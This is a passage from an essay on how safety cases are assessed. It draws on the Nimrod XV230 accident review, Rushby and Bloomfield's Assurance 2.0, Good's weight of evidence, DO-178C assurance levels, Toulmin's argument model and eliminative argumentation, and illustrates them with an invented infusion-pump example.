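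| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 such leaks in 1988, and by 2006 operational aircraft had one a fortnight |

The case also missed the most likely source of the fuel. During refuelling in the air, fuel could overflow from a valve just ahead of that zone, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in through joints. This had happened before in service. Haddon-Cave thought it at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft had failed. If so, tests of each component would not have revealed the danger.

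All three organisations involved showed confirmation bias. They assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years, and thought they were writing down something they already knew. Nobody brought in the operators at RAF Kinloss, who would have known better. The operators had never heard of the original safety case, which was fully accessible only from one computer terminal at a BAE Systems site.

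The checks failed in more ordinary ways. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", and did not tell its customer how many, according to the review's summary as reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The project team didn't read the reports carefully, never properly appointed its own independent safety adviser, and signed off the work. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts that neither the ministry nor QinetiQ asked the intelligent questions that might have exposed the problem.

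### Competence or criteria?

Defenders of leaving the judgement to assessors can reply that the Nimrod safety case did not fail for lack of a criterion. Haddon-Cave concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if people had prepared the case with "proper skill, care and attention". Anyone who had walked round a Nimrod with the case in hand could have found that the fire suppression system was missing.

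The review's remedies fit this diagnosis. In a 2013 speech at the *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave said that many of its 84 recommendations aimed to clarify responsibility and simplify process, and complained of the "Byzantine complexity" of the ministry's rules and standards. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, the review recommended that the ministry do its safety case work in-house, call the documents "Risk Cases" and keep them succinct and easy to understand. The review did not recommend a pass mark. The ministry accepted 80 of the recommendations, including an independent airworthiness authority and a new structure of accountable duty holders.

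The reply is strong for the Nimrod, but weaker as a general defence. After any accident, people can call whoever approved the system incompetent, so the claim can't be tested without separate evidence of incompetence. The Nimrod case has such evidence, because people signed reports they hadn't read properly. We can therefore learn little from the accident about careful reviewers who read a case closely and still miss the flaw. Studying that would take experiments on reviewers.

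Independence was not enough either. QinetiQ was the independent adviser, but a reviewer can be free of the developer's influence and still check nothing. Major Holden, a former railway inspector, told Lord Cullen that safety auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Telling reviewers to ask that question, and what to examine to answer it, already requires written criteria.

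A crude rule against accepting a safety case while major hazards remain open or unclassified might have made a difference. The rule takes almost no judgement to apply, and the Nimrod case would have failed it. BAE Systems would have needed a duty to report how many such hazards remained, and people determined to sign might have ignored the rule, though breaking a definite rule is easier to notice than poor judgement.

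The review gives some support to the idea that guidance was missing. Hawkins quotes its finding that the philosophy of safety cases was clear but that there was "limited practical guidance" on how to construct one. That finding concerns writing cases rather than judging them, but the two are hard to separate, because an author who doesn't know what a good case contains can't tell when the work is finished. The Nimrod case is also a poor test of the defence standard's wording, because work on it began in 2001 and was nearly finished when the edition of Def Stan 00-56 that moved towards explicit arguments appeared.

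Events after the reforms are better evidence. By then the ministry had an independent regulator and named duty holders, which should have largely cured the problem if its only causes were unclear responsibility and a lack of independence. But the Military Aviation Authority found that too often a case was still just a store of safety evidence, with nothing linking it to the claim that the aircraft was safe. It also found in its audits that the requirement for a robust case was poorly defined, and so poorly understood. The authority responded with a manual that includes tables of questions, which is a step towards criteria.

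### Lists of review criteria

A written list of things that every reviewer must consider is a middle option between a pass mark and an open judgement. *Systematic Evaluation of (Safety) Assurance Cases* (Chowdhury, Wassyng and colleagues, 2020) proposes such a list, with separate criteria for the structure of a case and for its content. Most of the criteria would also work for security or reliability.

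The two kinds of check need different assessors. Anyone can check whether every claim eventually leads to evidence and whether the text defines its terms, but finding a gap like the pump's missing hazard takes knowledge of the setting. Assessors agree more easily on structural checks, but most of the errors in the Nimrod safety case would have passed them. For example, its claim about fire suppression was clear and relevant to the hazard, but false.

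Questions about content can still be specific enough to help. The Military Aviation Authority asks how far the end user helped describe how the aircraft would fly, and whether safety reports from service have confirmed or challenged the assumed strength of each safeguard. Answering honestly for the Nimrod would have meant involving the crews who used the cross-feed duct in flight and the maintainers who kept finding fuel leaks. The authority also asks owners to list their weak safeguards and justify accepting them. Owners therefore can't leave the subject out, but someone still has to decide whether the justification is good enough.

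Other lists also leave room for judgement through a single word. McGeorge and Glomsrud call the knowledge in a case strong if it is objective and relevant and there is "enough" of it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group expects arguments to withstand "reasonable" criticism. It also allows an assertion to stand without evidence if its truth is self-evident to practitioners in the field. The people who wrote and approved the Nimrod case treated the safety of an aircraft that had flown for 30 years as self-evident.

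## Validity as logic: steps that entail their conclusions

The people who signed the Nimrod safety case believed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. That reason wasn't good enough, and John Rushby's account of validity tries to explain what would be. In *The Indefeasibility Criterion For Effective Assurance Cases*, he quotes the definition of a safety case in Def Stan 00-56 and asks what "valid" means there, though he would prefer the word "sound". He starts from the purpose of a case, which he takes to be giving people a justified belief that the system has the property they care about. He then looks for a standard of justification that fits this purpose, rather than borrowing a definition of validity from a style of argument such as deduction.

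### The stopped clock

Plato equated knowledge with justified true belief. Rushby's *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (2017) uses an example from Bertrand Russell to show why this definition is too broad. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and concludes that it is two o'clock. Her belief is justified and true, but it is true only by luck, because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with two more examples of this kind, and more than 3,000 later publications cite it.

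A safety case's top claim can also be true by luck. Suppose the developer of an infusion pump leaves off the hazard list the possibility that someone hangs a bag ten times too strong. If a hospital's pharmacy happens to stock each drug in only one concentration, nobody there can make that mistake, so the pump never gives a dangerous overdose and the top claim is true. The claim will become false when the pharmacy changes supplier.

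Philosophers have proposed many ways to rule out lucky beliefs, and Rushby adopts one called indefeasibility. A justification is indefeasible if the person who holds it has considered every contingency so thoroughly that no new information would change their mind. Information that would change their mind is called a defeater. Alice's defeater is that the clock has stopped, and the pump developer's is that nurses sometimes hang the wrong concentration.

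Nobody can know that no defeater exists, so in practice Rushby requires only that assessors be unable to imagine one. He also drops the philosophers' requirement that the belief be true, since only an omniscient assessor could check it.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, hold that a case passes if its authors and assessors are confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision about the system. The finished case may therefore contain some known doubts, called residual doubts. For example, the pump's motor circuit might survive the failure of any one component, but two could fail together. The developer has to show that the likelihood of having misjudged such a doubt, combined with the worst possible consequence, is below some threshold. Small doubts can also add up. Ten points that a code-checking program leaves for people to review by eye may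 be acceptable, but a hundred may not.

Bloomfield and Rushby also use indefeasibility to decide when developers and assessors may stop. The guidance to Def Stan 00-56 recommends challenging a case but has no stopping rule. The weakness of Bloomfield and Rushby's rule is that it depends on who is imagining the possible defeaters. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case could imagine very little that would change their minds. Developers therefore have to search actively for defeaters and record each one with its answer, and Rushby wants several reviewers with different points of view to attack the result.

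### Why a gap is a problem

Suppose the pump developer argues from three controlled hazards to a safe pump and admits that the step is inductive. Rushby writes such a step like this, with p for the subclaims and c for the claim:

p1 AND p2 AND p3 SUGGESTS c

Some missing premise, a, would presumably make it deductive:

a AND p1 AND p2 AND p3 IMPLIES c

When a step's subclaims don't entail its claim, the step needs a further premise, *a*. If nobody can imagine any premise that would complete the step, it is a fallacy. If the developer knows anything about *a*, leaving it out is irresponsible. Rushby infers from the omission that the developer doesn't know what *a* is, and so can't tell how much doubt it represents. The gap between the subclaims and the claim is an unidentified defeater. A case with such a gap can't be indefeasible, so he requires deductive steps.

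The inference about the amount of doubt seems hasty. A manufacturer might know from field reports that one in twenty of its past hazard analyses missed something serious, without knowing what, if anything, the latest one missed. It could then roughly estimate the size of the gap. Rushby could answer that this is evidence about whether the list of hazards is complete, so the developer should add completeness as a claim and attach the evidence to it. His method allows for that, but the argument then shows only that it is better to write a gap down than to leave it open, not that its size is unknowable.

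Rushby's second reason is more practical. A real safety case is too large for anyone to hold in their head, so reviewers have to check it in pieces. They can check a deductive step on its own by asking whether the subclaims imply the claim, then check that each claim means the same thing in the step that establishes it and the step that uses it. An inductive step leaves them with a gap to assess. If the gap doesn't matter, the author could have called the step deductive. If another part of the case deals with the gap, reviewers have to find that part.

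His third reason is that there is no agreed theory of inductive argument, though other authors accept inductive steps and try to measure their strength.

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) call the resulting style of argument natural language deductivism. It has the form of a logical proof, but its premises are only "reasonable or plausible", so its conclusion is too. The philosopher Trudy Govier introduced the name as a criticism, because everyday arguments don't work this way. Bloomfield and Rushby don't dispute that, but they are interested only in safety cases and similar arguments, and they adopted the name "with pride".

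The requirement applies to finished cases. While a case is in progress, a developer can attach a side-claim reading "something missing here" to an inductive step, with no evidence beneath it, as a reminder of unfinished work. Even a finished case is allowed an exception. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby wanted reasoning to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary", and in 2024 they still allowed an author to acknowledge and manage a doubt that no deductive step could remove.

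### Building a case from blocks

Assurance 2.0 puts these ideas into practice. Bloomfield and Rushby developed a software tool for it, called Clarissa, with Honeywell and the University of Texas at Dallas. Argument steps can take any form in an ordinary safety case, but in Assurance 2.0 each must be one of five types, called building blocks. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) lists a sixth, the exact defeater. The table applies each block to the pump, with invented details.

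| Block | What it does | Use in the pump case |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "No dangerous overdose" becomes "never more than 20% above the prescribed dose in any hour" |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | One subclaim for each hazard |
| Substitution | Moves from one property, or one description of the system, to another | From "the circuit cut the motor in every test" to "the circuit cuts the motor whenever the software drives it too fast" |
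| Calculation | Works out a value from the values in the subclaims | The largest possible extra dose, from the motor's top speed and the time the circuit takes to act |
| Evidence incorporation | Attaches evidence to a claim about what people observed | From the test report to "the circuit cut the motor in all 400 tests" |
| Exact defeater | Supports a claim by refuting its opposite | Refuting "the valve lets the bag drain freely" |

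Any block can have a side-claim. The side-claim for a decomposition over hazards is that the developer has identified all the hazards and considered them one at a time and together. The substitution in the table also needs one, for example that the 400 faults represent the faults that can occur in use and that the circuit on the test bench is the same as the one in the pumps on sale.

In logic, a side-claim is just another subclaim. "If the list is complete, then controlling these hazards makes the pump safe" is equivalent to "if the list is complete and these hazards are controlled, then the pump is safe". Bloomfield and Rushby keep side-claims separate because they think the remaining doubts are often about side-claims, and that a reviewer should look there first.

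All the blocks except evidence incorporation are reasoning steps, which lead from claims to claims. Evidence incorporation brings observations of the real pump into the argument. People judge a reasoning step by whether the claim follows, and evidence by how strongly it supports the claim. Steps up from evidence are always inductive, so Rushby puts all the inductive doubt there.

Evidence normally enters in two steps. An evidence incorporation block supports a claim about "something measured", and a substitution block leads from that to a claim about "something useful". Separating the steps can expose a mistake, as Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate with an example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engines, which suggested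 armouring the fuselage. But the measurements came only from planes that had survived, so they supported the claim that a plane can survive heavy damage to its fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised armouring the areas with fewer holes, such as the engines.

In the pump case, the measured claim from the mock-ward trial is that no nurse bypassed the dose limits while observers watched. The useful claim is that nurses on real wards don't bypass them. The inference from the first claim to the second is easy to miss unless the safety case writes them as separate steps. It depends on a side-claim that nurses behave the same way when nobody is watching, and the developer has no evidence for that.

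### What a program can check

Checking validity is almost mechanical because there are so few kinds of step. A finished argument is valid if its diagram is connected, has a single top claim, and ends at the bottom only in evidence, assumptions marked as such, or accepted residual doubts. Clarissa enforces this structure as the author draws the argument, without interpreting the text of any claim.

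Validity is a weaker property than it may sound. Suppose a developer argued that the pump will never give a dangerous overdose because its casing is blue, and attached a photograph. The diagram would be connected, with one top claim and evidence at the bottom. That is enough to make the argument valid because Bloomfield and Rushby count each reasoning step as a premise. "If the casing is blue, the pump is safe" is one premise, "the casing is blue" is another, and the conclusion follows from the two together. The argument is unsound because the first premise is false.

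The same convention changes the verdict on the argument for the pump whose developer forgot to state that the list of hazards was complete. The argument is invalid on the usual reading, but it can pass the validity check in Assurance 2.0, where a person has to notice that the step is not deductive. The case fails on both readings, but the fault has a different name in each.

Rushby's definition of "valid" has changed. Rushby (2016), in *Assurance Cases and their Evidence Arguments*, calls a case valid only if its reasoning steps survive challenge and people judge them to be deductive. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, call a case "fully valid" if its steps are deductive and no defeaters remain unresolved except accepted residual doubts. To call it sound, assessors must also find the residual doubts negligible, the justification for every step satisfactory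 and the evidence strong enough. The phrase in Def Stan 00-56 seems to mean something much closer to soundness, so an assessor who reported only that a case was structurally valid would tell the Ministry of Defence very little.

Only people can judge soundness, because someone has to understand the claims and the written justification for each step. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this work as straightforward but not easy, because the assessor knows exactly what to decide at each step, though the decision may take expertise.

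Clarissa treats every step as accepted until somebody attaches a defeater to it, so a reviewer who reads nothing leaves the same record as one who agrees with everything. The Nimrod project team, which signed reports it hadn't read carefully, would have left a diagram with no defeaters. Requiring a named person to accept each step would take more time, but reviewers would be less likely to approve a step by accident without reading it carefully.

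Clarissa does help once reviewers object. If someone attaches a defeater to the claim that the valve clamps the tube, the program marks that claim and every claim above it as unsupported. The marks stay until somebody refutes the defeater or the developer changes the case. Even if the investigation shows that the valve claim is false, the top claim becomes "unsupported" rather than "false", because a failed argument that the pump is safe doesn't prove that it is dangerous.

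### Weighing evidence

Rushby objects to the obvious measure of support, P(C | E), the probability of the claim C given the evidence E, because even experts find it hard to estimate and it depends on what they believed beforehand. An assessor who was already confident in C will give a high figure even if the evidence added nothing.

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer what philosophers call confirmation measures. The one they use most often for comparing a claim with its opposite comes from I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking:

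weight of E for C = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

The fraction divides how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true by how likely it would be if the claim were false. The measure is the logarithm of this fraction, so it is zero when the evidence is equally likely either way and negative when the evidence counts against the claim. The assessor has to ask whether a bad system could have produced the same result.

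In the motor circuit example, the claim is that the circuit cuts the motor whenever the software drives it too fast, and the evidence is 400 successes in 400 tests. An engineer would be very confident of getting this result if the claim were true, with a small allowance for mistakes in the test rig, and surprised by it if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest representing "very confident" as 0.99 and "surprised" as 0.1, which gives a weight of log₁₀(0.99 / 0.1), or about 1.0.

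In the mock-ward trial, the claim is that nurses on real wards keep to the dose limits, and the evidence is that nobody in the trial bypassed them. If the claim is true, the developer would give that result a probability of 0.9. If it is false, the probability is still about 0.5, because nurses who know they are being watched tend to follow the rules. The weight of the evidence is log (0.9 / 0.5) = log 1.8, or about 0.26.

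These invented numbers show why the measure differs from P(C | E). Suppose the developer was initially 50% sure of the circuit and 90% sure of the nurses. By Bayes' rule, the tests raise confidence in the circuit to 91%, and the trial raises confidence in the nurses to 94%. The final probabilities make the claim about nurses look better supported, although the trial did very little to support it. Good's measure doesn't depend on the starting point. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the odds after the evidence to the odds before, and the trial less than doubled the odds.

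The same arithmetic supports Def Stan 00-56's requirement for diverse evidence. Suppose the developer, now 91% sure of the circuit, runs another 400 tests of the same kind. A faulty circuit that passed the first batch would probably pass the second too, say with probability 0.9, so another clean result raises confidence only to 92%. An independent analysis of the circuit's design might catch a fault that the tests could never reveal. If a faulty circuit had only a 0.1 chance of passing that analysis, a pass would raise confidence to 99%. Bloomfield and Rushby's general rule is to look for evidence that would be surprising, given what is already known, unless the claim were true.

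Good's measure can mislead when a claim goes beyond its evidence. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, someone draws a playing card and reports that it is an ace. The weight this gives to the claim "ace of hearts" is log 17, or about 1.2, which is more than the motor tests scored, although the claim has only a one in four chance of being true. The claim also implies that the card is red, but the weight for "red" is zero because an ace is as likely to be black as red. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require support for every part of a compound claim. "Ace of hearts" combines "ace", which has evidence, with "hearts", which has none. Assessors have to check that the evidence supports each part of a claim before they look at the number.

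Some critics doubt that people can estimate these probabilities. In a well-known experiment, people read that Linda is a bright philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most then judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which cannot be true. Bloomfield and Rushby favour a newer interpretation, in which people are judging how well the description supports each statement, so weighing evidence comes naturally to them. If that is right, it is only partly reassuring. People in the experiment accepted a statement with an unsupported part, "bank teller", because another part fitted the description, which is the same mistake as in the card example.

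Bloomfield and Rushby don't expect developers to calculate weights for every item of evidence. They think that words such as "low" and "high" are often enough, and that the main benefit comes from having to consider the opposite claim. Rushby recommends numerical experiments mainly to sharpen judgement and improve the lists of evidence in standards. In his scheme, people accept a claim as a premise once the weight of its evidence crosses a threshold, but he gives no value for it. Def Stan 00-56 doesn't specify how strong an argument must be, and Rushby's scheme leaves the same question open for each item of evidence.

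### Turning a gap into a claim

In the pump case, the side-claim that the three hazards are the only ones is the weakest point. Critics of deductive steps often pick this example, because nobody can be certain of having found every hazard. Rushby answers that the developer must have done some hazard analysis to find the three, and can use it as evidence that there are no others. The evidence would describe the method, how diligently people applied it and how well it has worked before.

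Suppose the pump developer's evidence is a two-day workshop at which engineers thought of only three hazards. If the list is complete, the workshop would almost certainly have ended this way, so the top of Good's fraction is 0.99. If a fourth hazard exists, it could easily have ended the same way, because engineers don't notice when they overlook a hazard. With 0.9 at the bottom, the weight is about 0.04, so the workshop is almost no evidence that the list is complete.

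Comparing the list with the FDA's published tables would be a better test, because it would probably reveal a missing hazard, as it does the wrong concentration. The developer must then change the pump as well as the argument, perhaps by adding a scanner that reads a barcode on each bag and rejects a mismatch. The developer also adds a fourth subclaim with its own evidence and rewords the side-claim to cover four hazards. The scanner may introduce new hazards, such as nurses scanning a spare label, so the developer has to repeat the hazard analysis.

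The comparison with the tables, not the side-claim, revealed the missing hazard, and a developer could have made that comparison without any theory of validity. Writing down the side-claim helped because it made the lack of evidence visible in the case until someone supplied it. An inductive step from three hazards to a safe pump doesn't show that this evidence is missing.

### Does this only move the doubt?

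Rushby anticipates the objection that the change only moves the doubt from the step to the evidence for a side-claim, leaving the pump no safer and nobody more certain about it. He replies that the change "is not a trick". Nobody can judge how serious a gap in reasoning is, because no evidence is attached to it, whereas a claim that there is no gap must have evidence that people can weigh and attack. He accepts that, strictly speaking, every assurance case is inductive, because nobody is omniscient, and he claims only to have gathered the uncertainty into one place.

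The reply seems right about hazards, where developers can draw on established methods, published lists and accident records. It is less convincing for side-claims without such evidence. An author can make any bad argument deductive by adding the premise "and nothing else matters". This is progress only if someone could find evidence against that premise. Otherwise, the side-claim names the gap in the argument without filling it.

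People can also support a side-claim with poor evidence. The Nimrod safety case could easily have included a side-claim that every serious hazard had been identified, citing 30 years of flying as evidence. Good's measure gives an assessor a reason to reject that evidence. Fuel had overflowed in service before without causing a fire, so a long accident-free record was quite likely even with the hazard present. But the assessor would have had to know about the overflows, or at least ask whether such a record could hide a rare hazard. The method shows assessors where to ask that question but doesn't ensure that they do.

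There is little direct evidence about whether people do this better with Assurance 2.0. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby reported "some success" in using the ideas to train several groups of engineers and managers, but gave no results.

### The puzzle of lower levels

Assurance is expensive, so most standards require less of it where a failure would do less harm. DO-178C, the aviation software guidelines, sorts software into levels by the worst effect a failure could have. Some of its objectives require independence, meaning that people other than the developers must do the checking.

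| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives requiring independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: prevents continued safe flight and landing | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous: for example, a large reduction in safety margins | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |

Rushby points out that this is awkward for the wording in Def Stan 00-56. If a case built to Level A is "compelling, comprehensible and valid", then a case with fewer objectives must have these qualities to a lesser degree or not at all. A case can be a little less compelling, but it is hard to see how an argument could be a little less valid, since its conclusion either follows or doesn't.

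His solution is to keep the logic the same at every level and lower the threshold for evidence. At Level A, for instance, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. At Level B, tests need only make each decision come out both true and false, so they support the same claim less strongly. On this account, "valid" means the same thing at every level, but the argument becomes less compelling as the level falls, much as the 2007 edition of Def Stan 00-56 allowed.

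If the pump's manufacturer also sold a model for liquid food, where a wrong rate does much less harm, it could test the motor circuit with 40 faults instead of 400. It could also have engineers review the software instead of using an automated analysis. It would then need some evidence that the reviewers were competent, but it would no longer need to argue that the analysis program was trustworthy. It could not save money by dropping the subclaim about free flow, because the conclusion would no longer follow.

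This account fits much of the table. Between Levels A and C, the number of objectives falls only from 71 to 62, while the number requiring independence falls from 33 to 8, so much of the saving comes from accepting less trustworthy checks of mostly the same things. The account's drawback is that two arguments can both count as sound although one has far weaker evidence, because the threshold the evidence must cross depends on the level. Someone who reads that a case is sound therefore also needs to know its level.

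Rushby at first wanted to lower the evidence threshold for lower-risk systems, but not the effort put into finding defeaters. In 2017 he recommended that developers justify indefeasibility "as rigorously as feasible" whatever the risk, because he saw no way to measure a weaker search for defeaters. By 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby allowed lower thresholds for rigour as well as evidence when the risk was low, but they still did not accept unsound arguments.

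Level D is harder to explain. Developers at the higher levels write two sets of software requirements, one general and one more detailed, and argue from the program to the detailed requirements and from there to the general ones. At Level D they skip the detailed set and argue directly from the program to the general requirements. Most engineers would find that less convincing, although no item of evidence has become weaker. In 2016 Rushby left the problem to future work and asked philosophers for help. Bloomfield and Rushby later suggested that the side-claim for the longer step would be harder to justify. Level D would then fit the scheme as a case with the same logic but a poorly supported premise. The loss of confidence may also depend on how the developer checks the program. Rushby doubts that the detailed requirements add anything if a formal proof connects the program directly to the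 general ones.

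## Compelling as the strength of an inductive argument

On an older view that is still common, safety arguments are inductive and differ in strength, and a compelling argument is one that is strong enough, given the harm a failure could do. On this view, the argument for Level D software is weaker than the argument for Level A, and the assessor has to decide whether it is strong enough. By contrast, Level D is awkward for anyone who thinks an argument's conclusion must either follow or not.

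Conlin, Brabazon and Lee (2003), in *Exploring the Role and Content of the Safety Case*, defend this view by pointing to what engineers know. British regulations for major industrial hazards required operators to "demonstrate" safety. In the dictionary sense, that means scientific proof, which nobody can give. Operators can only give an argument, and its strength depends on the science behind it. Engineers can forecast when a steel structure will fail with much more certainty than how a team will handle a complex problem. The safety case for the infusion pump depends on both kinds of knowledge, since a valve has to clamp a tube and nurses have to respect dose limits.

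### Toulmin's model

Stephen Toulmin, whose work shaped the CAE notation, wrote in the 1950s that formal logic neglects most of the reasoning people do. In one of his examples, scarcely any Swedes are Roman Catholics and Petersen is a Swede, so Petersen is almost certainly not a Roman Catholic. This is a good argument even though its premises could be true and its conclusion false. His model of an argument has six parts, which the table applies to one branch of the pump case, with invented backing.

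| Part | What it is | In the pump case |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion | A nurse who enters the wrong rate will not cause a dangerous overdose |
| Data | The facts offered for it | No nurse bypassed the dose limits in the mock-ward trial |
| Warrant | Why the facts support the claim | Nurses use a pump on a real ward much as they do in a realistic trial |
| Backing | Why anyone should trust the warrant | Trials of two earlier pumps correctly predicted how nurses used them |
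| Qualifier | How firmly the author holds the claim | "Probably" |
| Rebuttal | When the claim might fail | Unless busy nurses learn to bypass the limits |

Conlin and colleagues adopt Toulmin's rule that an argument must have the first four parts to be sound and the last two to be strong. "Sound" here means something like "complete", which is not how a logician would use the word. Admitting exceptions in the rebuttal makes an argument stronger because the reader then knows what to check. Conlin and colleagues complained that many operators tried to present a favourable picture of their sites, and thought the documents would be more credible if they stated their assumptions and limitations.

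They also found that most sections of these documents contained description but no argument. An operator would describe its safety management system, perhaps adapted from an international standard, and leave the reader to infer from its origins that it must be good. In Toulmin's terms, the operator had supplied data but no warrant connecting the data to that conclusion.

Conlin and colleagues raised the question of whether regulations could set a threshold by specifying a standard of proof, such as "on a balance of probabilities" or "beyond a reasonable doubt". Def Stan 00-56 doesn't give assessors even that much guidance.

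Rushby observed that safety engineers seem to have dropped the qualifier. There is also little evidence that the model helps people judge arguments. Rushby cites an experiment by Adelman and colleagues in which people used it to evaluate the arguments in two made-up magazine articles. The results were inconclusive, but he notes that judging a magazine article is not much like judging a safety case.

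### A separate argument about confidence

Backing tends to grow until it obscures the argument it supports. If the pump's developer explained who ran each test, how they were trained and who checked the equipment, the reader would soon lose track of how the pump prevents an overdose. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposes that developers write a safety argument, which explains how the system controls its hazards, and a separate confidence argument, which gives the reasons for believing the safety argument. The paper calls the combination an assured safety argument.

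Assurance claim points connect the safety argument to the confidence argument. Each is a mark on one link or item in the safety argument's diagram that refers the reader to the part of the confidence argument dealing with that link or item. The Safety-Critical Systems Club added claim points to the GSN standard in 2021. Hawkins has since given a rule for dividing material between the two arguments. Everything in the safety argument must play a direct part in the chain of causes leading to a hazard. "The valve clamps the tube when it leaves the pump" therefore belongs in the safety argument, while "A qualified technician measured the flow" belongs in the confidence argument.

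According to Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, the safety case's author has to argue at each claim point that there is credible support for the step, that its assurance deficits have been identified, and that the remaining deficits are acceptable. (Graydon, then at NASA, was one of the four people who devised the method.) A deficit is acceptable if counter-evidence is unlikely to exist or if the safety argument hardly depends on it.

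Suppose the pump's developer puts a claim point on the step from three controlled hazards to a safe pump. The support for that step is the two-day workshop, and one deficit is that no pharmacist attended. The developer can't easily call this deficit acceptable, because pharmacists know that hospitals stock the same drug in several concentrations, and the safety argument depends heavily on the list of hazards. The method would have revealed the missing hazard here, but only because somebody wrote down the right deficit.

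Rushby thinks that separating the confidence argument from the safety argument only makes them easier to read. He knows of no way to tell how much a confidence argument contributes or how much of it is enough. He also doubts that it has any logical role. A claim that removes a doubt about whether a conclusion follows is a missing premise and belongs in the safety argument, and he suspects that any other claim in a confidence argument serves no purpose.

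This criticism seems right for reasoning steps. The claim that the hazard list is complete is a premise, and moving it to a second diagram makes it easier to overlook. The criticism is much weaker for evidence. The technician's qualifications make it less likely that a faulty valve would have produced good test results, even though they aren't part of what makes the pump safe. Rushby himself wants assessors to weigh evidence in that way.

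### Challenging the argument while writing it

In his 2025 paper, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins argues that safety cases need a better process more than they need new notations. He says a compelling case must show that the developer has identified all the hazards and sufficiently reduced the risk from each. It needs a safety argument, a confidence argument, and an operational argument about what has to stay true while people use the system. The developer must also test the top claim while writing the argument, by listing the challenges to each layer and answering them before writing the next.

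Hawkins illustrates this with an insulin pump whose developer lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection as the hazards. The example shows five ways to answer a challenge.

| Challenge | Answer |
|---|---|
| Users might modify the pump | Rebut it: tests before release show that the pump is tamper-proof |
| The design document might not match the pump as made | Add a confidence argument about who wrote and checked the document |
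| Hospital staff might not use the pump as planned | Add an operational argument, with training records and audits to follow once the pump is in use |
| The hazard list might be incomplete | Add a confidence argument about how people compiled it, and monitor for new hazards in use |
| Someone has reported that patients can be allergic to the pump's materials | Change the argument: add the hazard to the list and a fourth claim about it |

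The allergy, which was reported from experience with earlier pumps, is the same kind of omission as the wrong concentration. The confidence argument for the hazard list is that the process was rigorous, clearly defined and correctly followed, that experienced people took part, and that others reviewed the result. The developer could probably have written all of this in good faith the day before the allergy report arrived.

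Hawkins would record the answered challenges in a view that readers can switch on or off. He tells developers to concentrate on challenges that could threaten the case, and still wants independent reviewers at the end. He doesn't say how strong the finished argument must be. The insulin pump is his own simplified example, and he leaves trials on complex systems and by other developers to future work.

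### Counting the doubts that remain

Eliminative argumentation takes this attention to challenges further. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein presented its core idea in *Eliminative Induction* at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute in 2013, taking it from the scientific method Francis Bacon described in 1620. A claim becomes more credible only as people remove reasons for doubting it, so a successful test doesn't support the claim until somebody explains which doubt it removes.

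Goodenough and colleagues sort doubts, which they call defeaters, into three kinds. Suppose someone argues that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim (Tweety is a penguin). An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence (Tweety is really a bat). An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference even if the evidence is true (Tweety is a young bird that can't fly yet). The developer looks for all three kinds throughout the argument, draws them on a diagram called a confidence map, and stops when a further doubt would no longer be credible.

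Their worked example is the claim that the key markings on a medical device are unambiguous. The evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities and trial logs that showed no user errors. They list six doubts about this evidence, including that the reviewers might have looked at an old design and that the logs might be inaccurate. They remove four, leaving the doubts that the users and the conditions in the trial might not have been typical. They write the confidence in the claim as 4|6, read "four out of six". It is not a fraction, and it does not mean that the claim is 67% likely to be true.

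The score looks like the measure of strength that the inductive view needs, but the pump shows what is wrong with it. Suppose the developer lists five doubts about the claim that a wrong rate will not cause a dangerous overdose:

1. Hospitals have reported overdoses from wrong rates on pumps with the same limits.
2. The observers recorded the trial inaccurately.
3. The trial used an older table of dose limits.
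4. The nurses in the trial were unusually experienced.
5. Nurses bypass the limits when nobody is watching.

A developer who removes every doubt except the fifth gets the same score, 4|5, as one who removes every doubt except the second, but the first developer's pump may kill someone. That developer could raise the score to 6|7 by splitting the second doubt into three, one for each hospital shift, and removing all three, without anyone learning anything new about nurses. The score also leaves out doubts that are not on any list, such as the wrong concentration, so a developer can remove every listed doubt and get full marks for the whole case while the pump can still deliver ten times the dose.

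Graydon traced the first two problems to a change in the meaning of the score. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen devised the score to rank scientific hypotheses, such as Karl von Frisch's hypothesis that bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch trained bees to find sugar on a blue card, then varied other things that might have guided them, such as shape and smell. Cohen ordered such tests from most to least relevant, and each test included all the earlier ones. A hypothesis that passed four tests had therefore always survived more than a hypothesis that passed three. The safety version is only a count, without the order or the nesting.

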